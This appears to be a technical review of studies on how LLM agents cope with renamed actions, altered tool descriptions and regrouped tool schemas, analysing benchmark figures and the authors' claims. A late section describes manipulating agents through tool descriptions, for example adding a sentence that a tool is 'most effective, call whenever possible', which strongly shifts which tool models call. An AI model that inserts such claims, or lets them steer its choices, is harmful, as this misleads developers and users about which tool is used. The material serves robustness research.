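Gu and colleagues suggest that the difference between environments depends on the number of actions an agent has to learn and the number of traces it learns from. An agent can learn what each action does when there are few actions and many traces, but memorizing strings is easier when there are many actions and few traces. SciWorld has 26 actions, ALFWorld has 13, and WebShop has two. AgentGym also supplies 3,930 WebShop traces, 11 times as many as AgentLM had.

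A rough check, dividing traces by actions, doesn't support this idea well. AgentLM had about 176 WebShop traces per action, almost as many as the 186 that AgentGym supplies for ALFWorld, yet it lost far more. AgentGym's weather environment should be the worst case, with 19 actions and only 16 traces for each, but the four trained models lost an average of 6 points there, compared with 3 before training, and almost never used an old name. The base model may matter more than the amount of data per action, since AgentLM started from Llama 2 and the AgentGym models from Qwen3 and Gemma 3. No experiment varied one of these while keeping the other fixed.

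### Old names after repeated corrections

Two of the failures show why error messages didn't help. In a WebShop task to find a men's dress shirt, a trained agent tried to select a filter with "click", although the prompt listed only "find" and "press". The environment replied that "click" was invalid and that the agent should use "press" instead. The agent then used "click" on a different filter and got the same reply. In ALFWorld, an agent tried "go to desk 1", was told to use "navigate to", and then tried "go to drawer 1".

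These agents didn't have to work out from a description what the new command meant, because the error message gave them the exact word. They evidently didn't take it up. The average number of old-name calls per task shows how common this was:

| Old-name calls per task (synonyms / symbols) | SciWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 3.69 / 6.70 | 0.83 / 0.39 | 0.04 / 0.00 |
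| Qwen3-14B, trained | 3.90 / 5.31 | 0.29 / 0.28 | 0.39 / 0.01 |
| Gemma3-4B, trained | 13.22 / 14.27 | 5.51 / 2.08 | 4.02 / 0.09 |
| Gemma3-12B, trained | 8.27 / 11.37 | 1.76 / 1.23 | 1.45 / 0.01 |
| Highest of the four before training | 0.15 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.43 / 0.01 |

The training traces for SciWorld average about 20 rounds, so 13 or 14 rejected calls per task take up much of an agent's working time. The same models almost never made this mistake before training, so this is the clearest sign in PIPE that training created a habit.

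Old-name calls explain Gemma3-4B's losses better on WebShop than on ALFWorld. On WebShop, the model makes 4.02 old-name calls per task and scores 50.6 with synonyms, compared with 0.09 calls and a score of 75.0 with symbols. Perhaps "press" triggers the old command because it is closer to "click" than "z2" is. On ALFWorld, the model makes fewer old-name calls with symbols than with synonyms but scores lower. Part of that loss must have another cause, such as confusing one of the thirteen symbols with another.

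Agents can also lose accuracy without using old names. GPT-5-mini fell from 21.9 to about 7 on both renamed versions of AgentGym's WebShop, though it made no calls with old names. In an example from the database environment, an agent used the new label "Reply" correctly but answered with the column heading "Total" instead of querying the database, then made up further questions and answers.

Untrained models can also keep using a familiar name after the prompt changes it. In SQLGym, where agents write database queries, PIPE changes only the tag that opens a block of code, from "sql" to "query" or "z". When the new tag was "query", Gemma3-4B still used "sql" 6.91 times per task, before any training on traces. GPT-4o-mini used it about once per task. The "sql" tag commonly marks such code, so these models presumably learned it long before anyone tested them as agents.

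### Agents that can still do the task

An agent that keeps writing an old name may still be choosing the right action. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned a Qwen and a Llama model on 3,981 positions, each paired with the correct move (up, down, left or right). When tested with the same commands, the models solved 98% and 92% of puzzles, respectively.

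The researchers then changed the commands to numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols, and stated the new meanings in the prompt, for example that 1 means up. Both models scored zero on all three versions. Next, the researchers kept the numbers in the prompt but had the game accept only the original words. Success rates returned to 93% and 90%. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they ignored the prompt's instructions for expressing a move.

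The models came to ignore the new instructions during training. Early on, most of their moves followed the instructions, but this share fell rapidly. Training therefore weakened an ability the models already had, probably because the commands never varied and the models could reduce their loss without reading them.

This is stronger evidence of an interface shortcut than a drop in accuracy alone. PIPE has no equivalent test in which only the old names work. The result may not fully apply to agents like AgentLM, because the Sokoban examples contained only the move, while AgentLM's traces include written reasoning before each action. When Lin, Sang and colleagues trained models on examples with reasoning, the models handled the new commands better, but still unevenly.

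### Measuring a preference for old names

Interface Reliance is a measure of which name an agent chooses when both work. Gu and colleagues list the original name and its synonym side by side in the prompt, explain that they do the same thing, and count how often the agent uses each. They run every task twice, with the old names first in one run and the new names first in the other, and average the results. For *K* tasks, the measure is

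$$\mathrm{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+\alpha}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+\alpha}\right)$$

where *n*<sub>old</sub> and *n*<sub>new</sub> are the numbers of calls with each name in task *k*. The constant α, usually 1, prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means no overall preference, and higher values mean a preference for the old names.

Suppose an agent does three tasks. In the first it makes nine calls with old names and none with new ones, in the second four and one, and in the third it makes no calls at all:

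| Old, new | Ratio with α = 1 |
|---|---|
| 9, 0 | (9 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 10 |
| 4, 1 | (4 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 2.5 |
| 0, 0 | (0 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 1 |

Averaging the logarithms and then exponentiating gives the geometric mean, which is the cube root of 10 × 2.5 × 1, or about 2.9. An ordinary average would give 4.5. Gu and colleagues chose the geometric mean because agents tend to stick with whichever name they use first, so one long task can produce a very large ratio. For example, GPT-3.5 had some tasks with 20 old-name calls and no new-name calls, and others with a single new-name call.

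Factors other than the agent's preference also affect the result. The task without calls counts as showing no preference, and leaving it out would raise the value from 2.9 to 5. Short tasks also keep the measure low, since an agent that makes only one call can't have a ratio above 2. Changing α changes the result too, with the same counts giving 3.8 for α = 0.5 and 2.2 for α = 2.

On SciWorld, the four AgentGym models had values from 0.22 to 0.88 before training, so they preferred the synonyms to varying degrees. After training, the values rose to between 2.65 and 7.69, which is consistent with the many old-name calls in that environment. On Wordle, where PIPE changes only the label "Action:", all values stayed close to 1.

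The AgentBench values are harder to interpret, again because there is no result for untrained Llama 2. AgentLM-13B has a value of 1.38 in the environment where agents control an operating system, but GPT-3.5 has 2.72 there without training on those traces. A table of ordinary averages in an appendix lists 0.25 for the trained Gemma3-4B on SciWorld, where the geometric mean is 7.69. An ordinary average can't be lower than the geometric mean of the same ratios, so the ratios in that table are probably inverted.

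### A collapse without a preference

AgentLM's WebShop score collapses after renaming, even though its Interface Reliance there is 1.00 for the 13B model and 0.93 for the 70B model. Gu and colleagues interpret values near 1 as a sign that an agent depends mostly on meaning, but that can't fully explain the WebShop results.

One explanation is that the two tests measure different things. The old names are listed in the prompt and work in the reliance test, but in the renaming test they are missing and the environment rejects them. An agent might have no preference between two listed names and still need to see the familiar one to recognize what kind of task it is doing. AgentLM-13B shows the reverse pattern on AgentBench's ALFWorld. It strongly prefers the old labels, with a reliance of 15.5, the highest of all, but replacing them with synonyms lowers its score only from 40 to 30.

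Tasks without any calls could also produce a value of 1. AgentLM-13B's value is exactly 1.00 whether α is 0.5, 1 or 2. With a consistent preference, the value would change with α, as it does for the untrained Qwen3-14B, whose values on WebShop are 0.33, 0.45 and 0.59. If the longer prompt, with two names for everything, had stopped AgentLM-13B from making any valid calls, its value would be 1.00 for all three settings of α.

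But an agent that always picked the name listed first would produce the same value, because it would use the old names in one run and the new names in the other, and the two would cancel out. So would an agent that used both names equally within each task. The paper doesn't give call counts for WebShop, so we can't tell these cases apart for the 13B model.

The 70B model's values are 0.92, 0.93 and 0.95. Since they are below 1, the model must have used the new names slightly more often than the old ones. It can therefore write "query" and "select", at least when "search" and "click" are also in the prompt. Its collapse to 2.3 when only the synonyms remain is probably due more to the absence of the familiar names from its prompt than to an inability to stop writing them. Counting old-name calls in the collapsed runs would help to check this, but Gu and colleagues published such counts only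 for AgentGym.

### Eight epochs of training

A fine-tuned agent's dependence on names can change as training continues. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AgentLM's traces for eight epochs and tested it after each one. On the database environment, early training raised the score with the original names, lowered the scores with new names and increased Interface Reliance. With more training, the scores with new names recovered, the gap between the original and new names narrowed, and Interface Reliance fell slightly.

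A developer who tracks only the score on the original environment would see steady progress in the early epochs and might stop training when the agent is most sensitive to changed names. Testing each checkpoint on a renamed copy of the environment would reveal the problem without requiring new tasks.

The recovery was weaker in the operating-system environment and appeared mainly with symbols. Gu and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are harder to overcome when names have no meaning, but this result suggests the opposite, since the names the agent learned to handle were the meaningless ones.

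On SciWorld, the performance gap between original and renamed versions stayed large for Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B through all eight epochs, and their reliance stayed high. Longer training therefore does not reliably fix the problem, though it could have changed some of the AgentGym results above, because those models were trained for only one epoch.

### The earlier test in AgentRefine

A year before PIPE, Fu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRefine*, ran a smaller test on 134 ALFWorld tasks. They made four small changes to how commands or objects are written, and adapted the environment to match. The success rates, in percent, were:

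| | Original | "clean X with Y" → "clean X using Y" | "go to" → "move to" | "take X from Y" → "from Y take X" | No space before item numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.4 | 23.1 | 24.6 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| AgentGym | 61.9 | 29.1 | 49.2 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2 | 21.6 | 51.4 | 27.6 | 52.2 |
| AgentRefine | 44.8 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 54.5 | 45.5 |

The first change also applies to the heating and cooling actions. AgentGym and Agent-FLAN here refer to Llama 3 models trained on those projects' traces, some of which come from ALFWorld. AgentRefine was trained on synthetic environments and not on ALFWorld.

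The averages that Fu and colleagues report also include the original score and a fifth "perturbation", which is actually retraining without ALFWorld traces. Over the four changes in the table alone, the average drop is 24 points for AgentGym, 29 for Agent-FLAN and 1.5 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first two happen to be close to the published drops of 25.6 and 30.4.

This agrees with PIPE, where the trained models lost 14 to 24 points on AgentGym's copy of ALFWorld and the untrained ones lost less than 4. The size of an edit is evidently a poor predictor of the damage it does. PIPE renames all thirteen actions, but changing only "with" to "using" halved the AgentGym agent's success. That edit did more harm than replacing "go to", even though agents need "go to" in almost every task and "with" only in those where they clean, heat or cool something.

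The two tests give different results for Agent-FLAN. Gu and colleagues noted that its scores dropped only slightly outside WebShop and suggested that its training method might help. But the version they tested solved no ALFWorld tasks even with the original labels, so its score there couldn't fall. In Fu and colleagues' test, Agent-FLAN starts with the highest score and its score falls the most.

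Fu and colleagues credit AgentRefine's stability to training on traces in which an agent makes mistakes and then corrects them, but their control experiment doesn't support this. With 8,000 traces, the agent averaged 48.5% over the four changes. An agent trained on the same amount of data without mistakes and corrections averaged 48.7%. Both had scored about 49% before the changes. Neither had seen ALFWorld's commands in training, so their stability could be explained simply by their not having learned the original wording.

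Learning to correct mistakes might still help with the repeated errors, which also occur when nothing has been renamed. In SciWorld, Agent-FLAN tried to visit drawers and countertops that exist only in ALFWorld. In a text adventure, it alternated between "go to cell", which had already failed, and asking for a list of valid actions. These agents seem to have trouble using feedback in general, so the calls to old names in PIPE may partly reflect that weakness and not only a reliance on particular words.

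*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agent system can also learn from ALFWorld without becoming so sensitive to its commands. The researchers left Llama-3-8B-Instruct unchanged and used data from ALFWorld and two other environments to train a second model to judge its attempts. The first model makes five attempts at each task, and the second picks the best. This system scored 54.5% on the original tasks and between 48.5% and 54.5% after the four changes. The second model doesn't write commands, so it can't repeat outdated ones it saw in training. The other agents had only one attempt per task, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

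## Descriptions that are reworded, misleading or in conflict with the tool's name

The renaming tests so far keep a correct description next to each new name, so they show only indirectly whether a model reads the description. Changing the descriptions is a more direct test. The broadest test of this kind is *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), formerly RobustBench-TC. It tests 21 models on 22 kinds of change, using 199 single-turn tasks from five existing benchmarks, including BFCL and RoTBench. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues trained two of the models themselves, on changed examples, with a method named ToolRL-DR.

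The changes fall into four groups. Typos and rewording, in the user's question or in the tools' documentation, lowered every model's score by less than 5 points on average. Duplicate or similar tools in the list usually lowered scores by 10 to 20 points. Runtime errors lowered them by about 30, and notes about a tool's cost or speed, often combined with a misleading name, lowered them by about 40.

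### Reworded documentation

For the rewording tests, GPT-5-mini paraphrased each description and was told to keep the meaning, technical details and approximate length. For example, "Retrieve a list of collectable items" became "Obtain a list of collectible items". Averaged over the 21 models, reworded tool descriptions lowered accuracy by 0.3 points and reworded parameter descriptions by 0.7. The error margin for a single model is about 9 points, so these losses are indistinguishable from zero. Most of the group's small loss comes from typos in the question, which lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points.

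This is good news for developers who edit their documentation, but it doesn't show that the models use the descriptions, because the tool names stayed the same and a model that ignored descriptions would also pass. The tool lists are also short, averaging 3 to 8 tools depending on the source, so the name is often enough to identify the right one.

A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning scored 63.8% with both the original and the reworded tool descriptions. On one task, it had to look up the members of an organization before booking a meeting. It made the right call with the original description, but with the reworded one it decided the tool couldn't filter out people who were traveling and made no call. Since its score didn't change, the model must have gained a correct answer elsewhere.

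Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning slightly, for example by turning "standard deviation" into "variance measure". This seems rare, as GPT-5.4 compared a sample of about 200 original and changed texts and found no shift in intent.

### Cheaper tools and misleading names

The cost and speed tests require a model to use the tool descriptions, which give each tool's cost or response time. Zhou and colleagues add a preference to the user's request, such as "Please use a cost-effective option", and add a near-copy of the required tool to the list. The copy is more expensive or slower, but its name ends in something like "_Budget" or "_Fast". In the most common error, which Zhou and colleagues call name bias, the model picks the tool with the promising name even though its description lists a higher cost.

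They also ran versions in which the copy's name has a neutral ending, "_1", and versions with abbreviated names. These are the average scores of the 21 models:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original tasks | 66 |
| Cost notes, misleading ending | 32 |
| Speed notes, misleading ending | 30 |
| Cost notes, neutral ending | 41 |
| Speed notes, neutral ending | 40 |
| Cost notes, abbreviated name | 10 |
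| Speed notes, abbreviated name | 13 |

Misleading endings account for about 10 points of the loss. The true figure may be higher, because a published example of the misleading version has the neutral ending "_1".

In the neutral versions, where nothing in the names misled them, the models averaged only 40 to 41%. A model that ignored the notes and picked one of the two near-copies at random would get about half of its original score, or 33%, so most of the models seem to make little use of the notes. The comparison is approximate because one of the five source benchmarks has no cost or speed versions but still counts towards the original score.

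The scores for abbreviated names have a different explanation. For the question "What is the capital of Brazil?", the original tool list includes "country_info.capital". The changed list adds "cou_info.cap", the only tool the answer key accepts. The reinforcement-trained Qwen model called "country_info.capital" and failed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it didn't consult the description, but the old tool is still on the list and the question doesn't mention cost or speed, so even a model that read both descriptions would have little reason to switch.

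The 21 models lose an average of 55 points on the two abbreviated versions and 31 on the other four. OpenAI's o4-mini loses 60 points on the abbreviated versions and 13 on the others, so its overall loss of 33 points comes mostly from the questionable answer key.

One comparison suggests that further training can weaken a model's use of descriptions. Leaving out the abbreviated versions, Qwen3-32B scores about 60% or more on three of the remaining four, well above the average. LoopTool-32B and MUA-RL-32B, which are built on Qwen3 with further reinforcement learning on tool use, score between 31% and 43% on the same three, at least 17 points lower each time. Zhou and colleagues ran all three models with the same settings. At 8 billion parameters, however, the models with further training average 2 to 5 points more than Qwen3-8B. This may be because the larger Qwen3 model was better at using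 descriptions to begin with and so had more of that ability to lose.

### One model before and after training

The benchmark includes three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, which allows a comparison of training methods from the same starting point. One is the general instruction-following model, one had supervised training on tool calls, and one had reinforcement learning. None had seen the benchmark's changes in training. Their scores, in percent, were:

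| | General | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 60.8 | 59.8 | 63.8 |
| Typos and rewording | 59.4 | 57.9 | 61.8 |
| Duplicate or similar tools | 41.3 | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Cost and speed notes | 16.2 | 15.5 | 18.8 |
| Runtime errors | 37.1 | 2.1 | 32.3 |
| All changes together | 39.0 | 26.7 | 40.4 |

Runtime errors cause nearly all of the supervised model's extra loss in the bottom row, so that row alone overstates how fragile supervised training made the model. Without these errors, the general model averages 40.0%, the supervised one 39.3% and the reinforcement-trained one 44.5%. With reworded tool descriptions, the supervised model scores 59.8%, the same as with the original ones.

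In the runtime tests, a program intercepts the model's first call and returns an error message, such as a timeout. The model then has to make a correct call on its next turn. After a timeout, the general model succeeds in 54.3% of cases, the reinforcement-trained one in 47.7% and the supervised one in 3.5%. The supervised model's failures resemble those of the trace-trained agents that kept using old commands after repeated corrections, although here the tool list doesn't change.

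Some tests are less realistic than others. After an "invalid credentials" error, the scoring requires another call, although an identical call would presumably fail again in practice. These cases don't explain the supervised model's collapse, since it scores below 4% after every type of error.

In this experiment, supervised training did little to change how the model responds to altered documentation. The model may still read documentation poorly, since all three versions score below 20% on the cost and speed tests. The general model does no better than the supervised one, so the low scores must come from earlier training, the model's small size or the tests themselves.

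### Separating the name from the description

The benchmark's cost and speed tests change the request, the list and the description at once. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these changes more cleanly in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, the source of the earlier example of a distance tool that only returns a constant. They built a sandbox, OpenAgent, with 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing, such as one that finds a place's coordinates from its name and another that finds its name from a phone number. Random strings replace the real names and phone numbers, so a model can't answer from memory.

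The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 tasks in two ways. One version imitated recorded solutions for 800 steps. The other had 280 steps of reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for the right format. They then tested both on 880 tasks about other places, each requiring between one and six steps. Their main changes, applied to one tool at a time, look like this for the tool that returns adult ticket prices:

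| Change | Tool name | Description |
|---|---|---|
| None | get_adult_cost_by_name | returns half the full price |
| Synonym | fetch_grownup_price_using_name | the same |
| Random identifier | Tool_r6t7 | the same |
| Trap | get_adult_cost_by_name | now only for service fees |
| Changed rule | get_adult_cost_by_name | returns a tenth of the full price |

In the trap, the list also includes "fetch_grownup_price_using_name", which does what the old tool did. A model that reads descriptions should switch to it.

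Lv and colleagues published accuracies for every tool and checkpoint. The table below gives the accuracy on unchanged tasks, followed by retention under each change. Retention is the average over three tools, or two for the price rule, and all numbers are percentages:

| Training | Unchanged | Synonym | Random identifier | Trap | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 93 | 76 | 71 | 100 |
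| Supervised, 200 steps | 65.6 | 98 | 74 | 53 | 114 |
| Supervised, 400 | 80.8 | 93 | 72 | 58 | 91 |
| Supervised, 600 | 81.6 | 96 | 77 | 60 | 89 |
| Supervised, 800 | 82.3 | 95 | 79 | 61 | 88 |
| Reinforcement, 40 steps | 54.0 | 99 | 98 | 89 | 113 |
| Reinforcement, 80 | 73.6 | 97 | 88 | 86 | 108 |
| Reinforcement, 160 | 81.8 | 98 | 91 | 81 | 100 |
| Reinforcement, 240 | 91.5 | 99 | 94 | 75 | 101 |
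| Reinforcement, 280 | 91.4 | 99 | 94 | 75 | 101 |

Lv and colleagues conclude that supervised training makes a model depend on familiar names, that this dependence grows as training continues, and that reinforcement learning teaches the model to rely on what descriptions mean. The reinforcement-trained model clearly retains more of its performance at the end of training. The other claims fit only some of the tests.

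### Random identifiers

With random identifiers, the supervised model retains 79% of its accuracy after 800 steps, about the same as the untrained model's 76%. During training, retention dips from 74% to 72% and then rises. If supervised training had taught the model to recall the old names instead of reading, retention should have ended up well below the untrained model's.

The supervised model compares less favorably when the drop is measured in points. It loses 17 points on average, while the untrained model loses 7 from a starting score of only 29%. The untrained model's retention is only a rough baseline, because it fails most tasks for other reasons and the ones it solves may be simpler. With random identifiers, the supervised model still scores far higher, at 65% against 22%.

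Lv and colleagues also point to a sharp rise in invalid calls. When the distance tool gets a random identifier, the supervised model's error rate increases 74-fold, from only 0.13% to 9.5%. This is still below the untrained model's error rate of 19% under the same change.

Another test inserted short additions into the names, so that the price tool became "get_1_adult_cost_by_name". The supervised model's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 66.9%, about as far as with the random identifier (66.8%) and much further than with the synonym (78.5%). Loss of meaning can't explain this drop, because the new name is as easy to understand as the old one. The model probably writes the familiar name out of habit when the new one starts the same way. In a transcript from a similar test, it called "search_map_coordinates" although the list contained "search_for_map_coordinates", received an error and then made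 up the coordinates it needed.

This habit is stronger for some tools than for others. The corresponding additions to the names of the distance and coordinate tools lowered the supervised model's accuracy by less than a point.

### Familiar names with new descriptions

Supervised training does the most harm in the trap. After 800 steps, the supervised model retains 61% of its accuracy, compared with 71% for the untrained model. The supervised model retains 95% when the same new name appears without the old one, so it can use the replacement tool. Most of its loss must therefore come from the familiar name being listed with a new description.

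The rate of calls to the old tool supports this, averaging 3.7% for the untrained model, 17.7% for the supervised one and 3.8% for the reinforcement-trained one. Supervised training made the model nearly five times as likely to use a tool whose description no longer fits, which is strong evidence of an interface shortcut. However, the supervised model's rate was highest early in training, at 24% after 200 steps, and then declined while retention rose from 53% to 61%.

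Only the reinforcement-trained model's retention falls steadily in this test, from 89% after 40 steps to 75% at the end. Its final retention is only slightly above the untrained model's, and it calls the old tool at almost the same rate. Reinforcement learning seems not to have created the habit, but there is little sign that it taught the model to read descriptions more carefully.

These percentages understate the problem because many tasks don't need the altered tool. Distance questions make up about 28% of the dataset. When the distance tool is altered, the supervised model loses 31 points and the reinforcement-trained model loses 23, so both must fail most of the questions that depend on it.

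Not all of this loss comes from using the old tool. When the coordinate tool is the trap, the reinforcement-trained model calls it only 0.14% of the time but still loses 18 points. The model also makes 2.45 calls per task instead of the usual 2.68, so it may sometimes skip the lookup.

A model that calls the old tool may still have read the description. In one transcript with the constant-distance tool, the model evidently had, because it wrote that neither place had a recorded location and that it would therefore use the fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai. It then entered the two cities' coordinates and gave the result as its answer.

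The trap results that Lv and colleagues highlight show larger losses than these averages. In the table that introduces their remedy, PAFT, which adds altered traces to the training data, the supervised model has relative losses of 67.7%, 53.9%, 51.3% and 50.4% at the four checkpoints. These figures match the results for the price tool alone, where every supervised checkpoint did worst. The 50.4% loss, after 800 steps, is a drop in accuracy from 82.3% to 40.8%, or 41.5 percentage points. Averaged over all three tools, the drop is 32.5 points, a relative loss of 39%.

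### A changed price rule

The price rule tests whether a model applies a new description when the tool is still the right one to call. A user asks for the full price of a ticket, and the tool returns a discounted one. In training, adult tickets cost half the full price, so the model had to double the result. In the test, the description gives a factor of 0.1, so the model has to multiply the result by ten.

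After 800 steps, the supervised model loses 13 points when the adult rule changes and 6 when the child rule changes from 0.2 to 0.1. The fully trained reinforcement model loses nothing. This is the only test of the four in which the supervised model's retention falls at every checkpoint, so it fits the claim that longer training makes the problem worse. After 200 supervised steps, however, the model does 14% better with the changed rules than without them. A new discount can't make the tasks easier, so some other difference in the prompt probably helped.

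Prices come up in about a third of the dataset. If all of these questions used the adult tool, a loss of 13 points over all tasks would equal about two in five of them. Many ask about child tickets, so the loss falls on fewer questions, and the model gets a large share of those wrong.

One published error shows how this can happen. The tool returned 18.8, and the supervised model correctly took the discount factor of 0.1 from the new description and wrote that it had to divide 18.8 by 0.1, but it then gave the result as 94 instead of 188. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the memorized factor of 0.5, but dividing by 0.5 would have given 37.6. The model may have mixed the two rules, since 94 is half of 188, or it may have made an arithmetic mistake.

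The sandbox results come from one base model and a small set of tools. Lv and colleagues repeated some of the tests after replacing the distance tool with a real driving-distance service and retraining both models. The reinforcement-trained model again retained more accuracy with synonyms, small additions and random identifiers. They did not report repeating the trap or the changed price rule, the tests that depend most on the description.

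### Descriptions that advertise a tool

Models respond to descriptions when nothing else distinguishes two tools. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took BFCL tasks with a single function and added a second copy of it, giving the two copies names that differed only in a final "1" or "2". They then edited one copy's description and counted how often a model called each copy correctly.

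They first left both descriptions the same and found a strong preference for whichever tool came first. GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B used the first in 76.7% and never used the second. To balance this out, they ran every later comparison in both orders. The percentages of cases with correct calls to the edited and the original tool were:

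| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1, edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B, edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective, call whenever possible | 78.3 / 10.5 | 66.9 / 8.5 |
| Actively maintained | 79.7 / 18.6 | 47.7 / 27.1 |
| An example of how to use it | 47.3 / 41.9 | 46.7 / 29.3 |
| Developed by Google | 66.7 / 46.5 | 37.4 / 37.6 |

The figures in a pair can add up to more than 100 because a model may call both tools. The strongest edit adds a sentence claiming that the function is "the most effective" for its purpose and that models should call it whenever possible. With this edit, both models use the edited tool more than seven times as much. Some of the other edits work on GPT-4.1 but not on Qwen. The edits barely affect whether the model makes a correct call to at least one of the tools, as expected when the tools are identical.

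Qwen's result is striking because the model tends to choose the first tool. The edited tool came first in half of the cases, which could account for about 38 of the 66.9 points. The other 28 or so must come from cases where it came second, so the claim made Qwen skip the first tool about three-quarters of the time.

Fine-tuned tool callers respond to such claims too. Faghih and colleagues pooled results from ten models, five of them fine-tuned for tool calling, including newer versions of Hammer and xLAM. When the other copy's description contained the strongest type of claim, the ten models used the original tool correctly in only 7.3% of cases on average. The fine-tuned models can't have averaged more than about 15%, even if the five general models never used it correctly. If the fine-tuned models had ignored descriptions, they would have used both copies about equally often across the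 two orders.

A fine-tuned model that fails a trap like the one in OpenAgent may therefore still use descriptions but give more weight to a familiar name. It may also respond to parts of a description that have little to do with the tool's function. In the pooled results, an unsupported claim of quality changed the models' choices a great deal, while rewriting a description in a professional or casual tone hardly changed them (about 46.5% against 44%), which agrees with the small effect of paraphrasing in AgentRobustBench.

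*BiasBusters* (2025) found that the best predictor of how often a model selects a tool is how closely the meaning of the tool's description matches the user's question. But the measured features explained less than 40% of the variation in how often models selected each tool, and some preferences remained even after the researchers removed most of the meaningful text. Continuing a model's pretraining on text that favored one tool made the model choose that tool more often, but never in a dominant share of cases, so exposure in training can explain only part of such preferences.

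*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) tested five models on similar tools that differed in their names, descriptions, parameters or position in the list. Models were more likely to choose a tool if its description explained the parameters. Names mattered less than descriptions, and often less than position. This seems to contradict the name bias that Zhou and colleagues found, but their misleading names directly matched the user's request for something cheap or fast. The parameter schema had the largest and most consistent effect. Models preferred tools that list their inputs as separate top-level fields.

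## Regrouped tools, restructured arguments and longer tool lists

Developers sometimes reorganize a set of tools by combining a dozen functions into one, splitting one function into several, or requiring a series of calls where one used to be enough. These changes often lower the accuracy of general models far more than renaming does, even though the same actions remain available and a model that follows the new schema closely should be able to adapt.

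### Nine ways to rewrite a set of tools

In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), Liu, Tan and colleagues wrote twelve sets of simulated tools for purposes such as home heating, calendars and car navigation. The sets have 13 to 18 functions each, 168 in total. A program rewrites the schemas with nine operators, and a decoder translates the model's calls back into calls to the original functions before running them. The 2,748 requests and the actions they require stay the same.

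Suppose a user wants the upstairs heating set to 21 degrees. In four versions of the schema, the model has to write these calls:

```
Native:      set_thermostat(zone="upstairs", mode="heat", temperature=21)

Merged:      execute(operation="set_thermostat",
                     set_thermostat::zone="upstairs",
                     set_thermostat::mode="heat",
                     set_thermostat::temperature=21)

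Split:       set_thermostat_mode_heat(zone="upstairs", temperature=21)

Multi-call:  begin_set_thermostat()        (returns an ID, say "t1")
             set_set_thermostat_zone(txn_id="t1", zone="upstairs")
             set_set_thermostat_mode(txn_id="t1", mode="heat")
             set_set_thermostat_temperature(txn_id="t1", temperature=21)
             commit_set_thermostat(txn_id="t1")
```

The merged version turns all thirteen heating functions into options of a single tool. The split version moves the mode into the tool's name, so one tool becomes five. In the multi-call version, only the last call changes the heating.

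A model solves a task if

$$D_v(c_1,\dots,c_n) = G$$

where *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c<sub>n</sub>* are its calls, *D<sub>v</sub>* is the decoder for schema version *v*, and *G* is the collection of native actions that the task requires, including their arguments. Order doesn't matter but repeats do, so a model that takes a wrong action and then reverses it still fails. If a call doesn't fit the schema, the environment rejects it with an error message and the model can try again.

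Liu and colleagues tested nine open models on 32 versions of the schemas and two closed models on 13. All eleven are general models without further training on these tools. The scores of one of them, Qwen3-4B, show how much the operators differ:

| Operator | Change to the thermostat tool | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 77 |
| Merge | All heating functions become options of one tool | 36 |
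| Split | Values such as "heat" move into the tool's name | 76 |
| Nest | The arguments move into an "options" object | 77 |
| Rename | The name becomes "fn_1748c5" | about 75 |
| Strip descriptions | Only names and types remain | 78 |
| Reorder arguments | "temperature" comes first | 78 |
| Transaction | Separate calls open, fill in and confirm the action | 28 |
| Reference resolution | An extra call exchanges "upstairs" for a reference code | 77 |
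| Schema discovery | An extra call fetches the list of functions and arguments | 7 |

Changes within a single tool do little harm to the other open models either. Nesting, reordering and removing descriptions each change their scores by at most 4 points. Opaque names lower scores by at most 3 points, except for Qwen2.5-7B, which falls from 54% to 27%. Most of these models can evidently identify a tool from its name or its description alone.

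Names aren't always informative enough to make up for missing descriptions. When Liu and colleagues removed the descriptions from BFCL's multi-turn tasks, Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 73% to 50%.

### Merged tools

The effect of merging depends on the model and on how the merged tool takes its arguments. The flat form, shown above, has separately labeled arguments for every function. The nested form puts the arguments of all functions in one shared object. In the union form, each function has its own object, and the model selects a function by filling in that object. These are the changes in points when each set of tools becomes a single tool:

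| | Native (%) | Flat | Nested | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77 | −41 | −45 | −74 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77 | −70 | −73 | −74 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76 | −1 | −33 | −22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | −5 | −28 | −24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79 | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83 | −6 | −60 | −47 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84 | −1 | −64 | −2 |

The nine open models in the main comparison have a median loss of 17 points with the flat form, but four lose 5 points or less and three lose 41 or more. Gemma-4-12B solves no tasks with the flat form but loses only 3 points with the union form, so a developer who tested one form would learn little about the other.

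The nested form is hard even for the Qwen3.5 models, which handle the flat form well. The nested structure doesn't show which arguments belong to which function, so the model has to work this out from their names. Part of the loss may come from this missing information.

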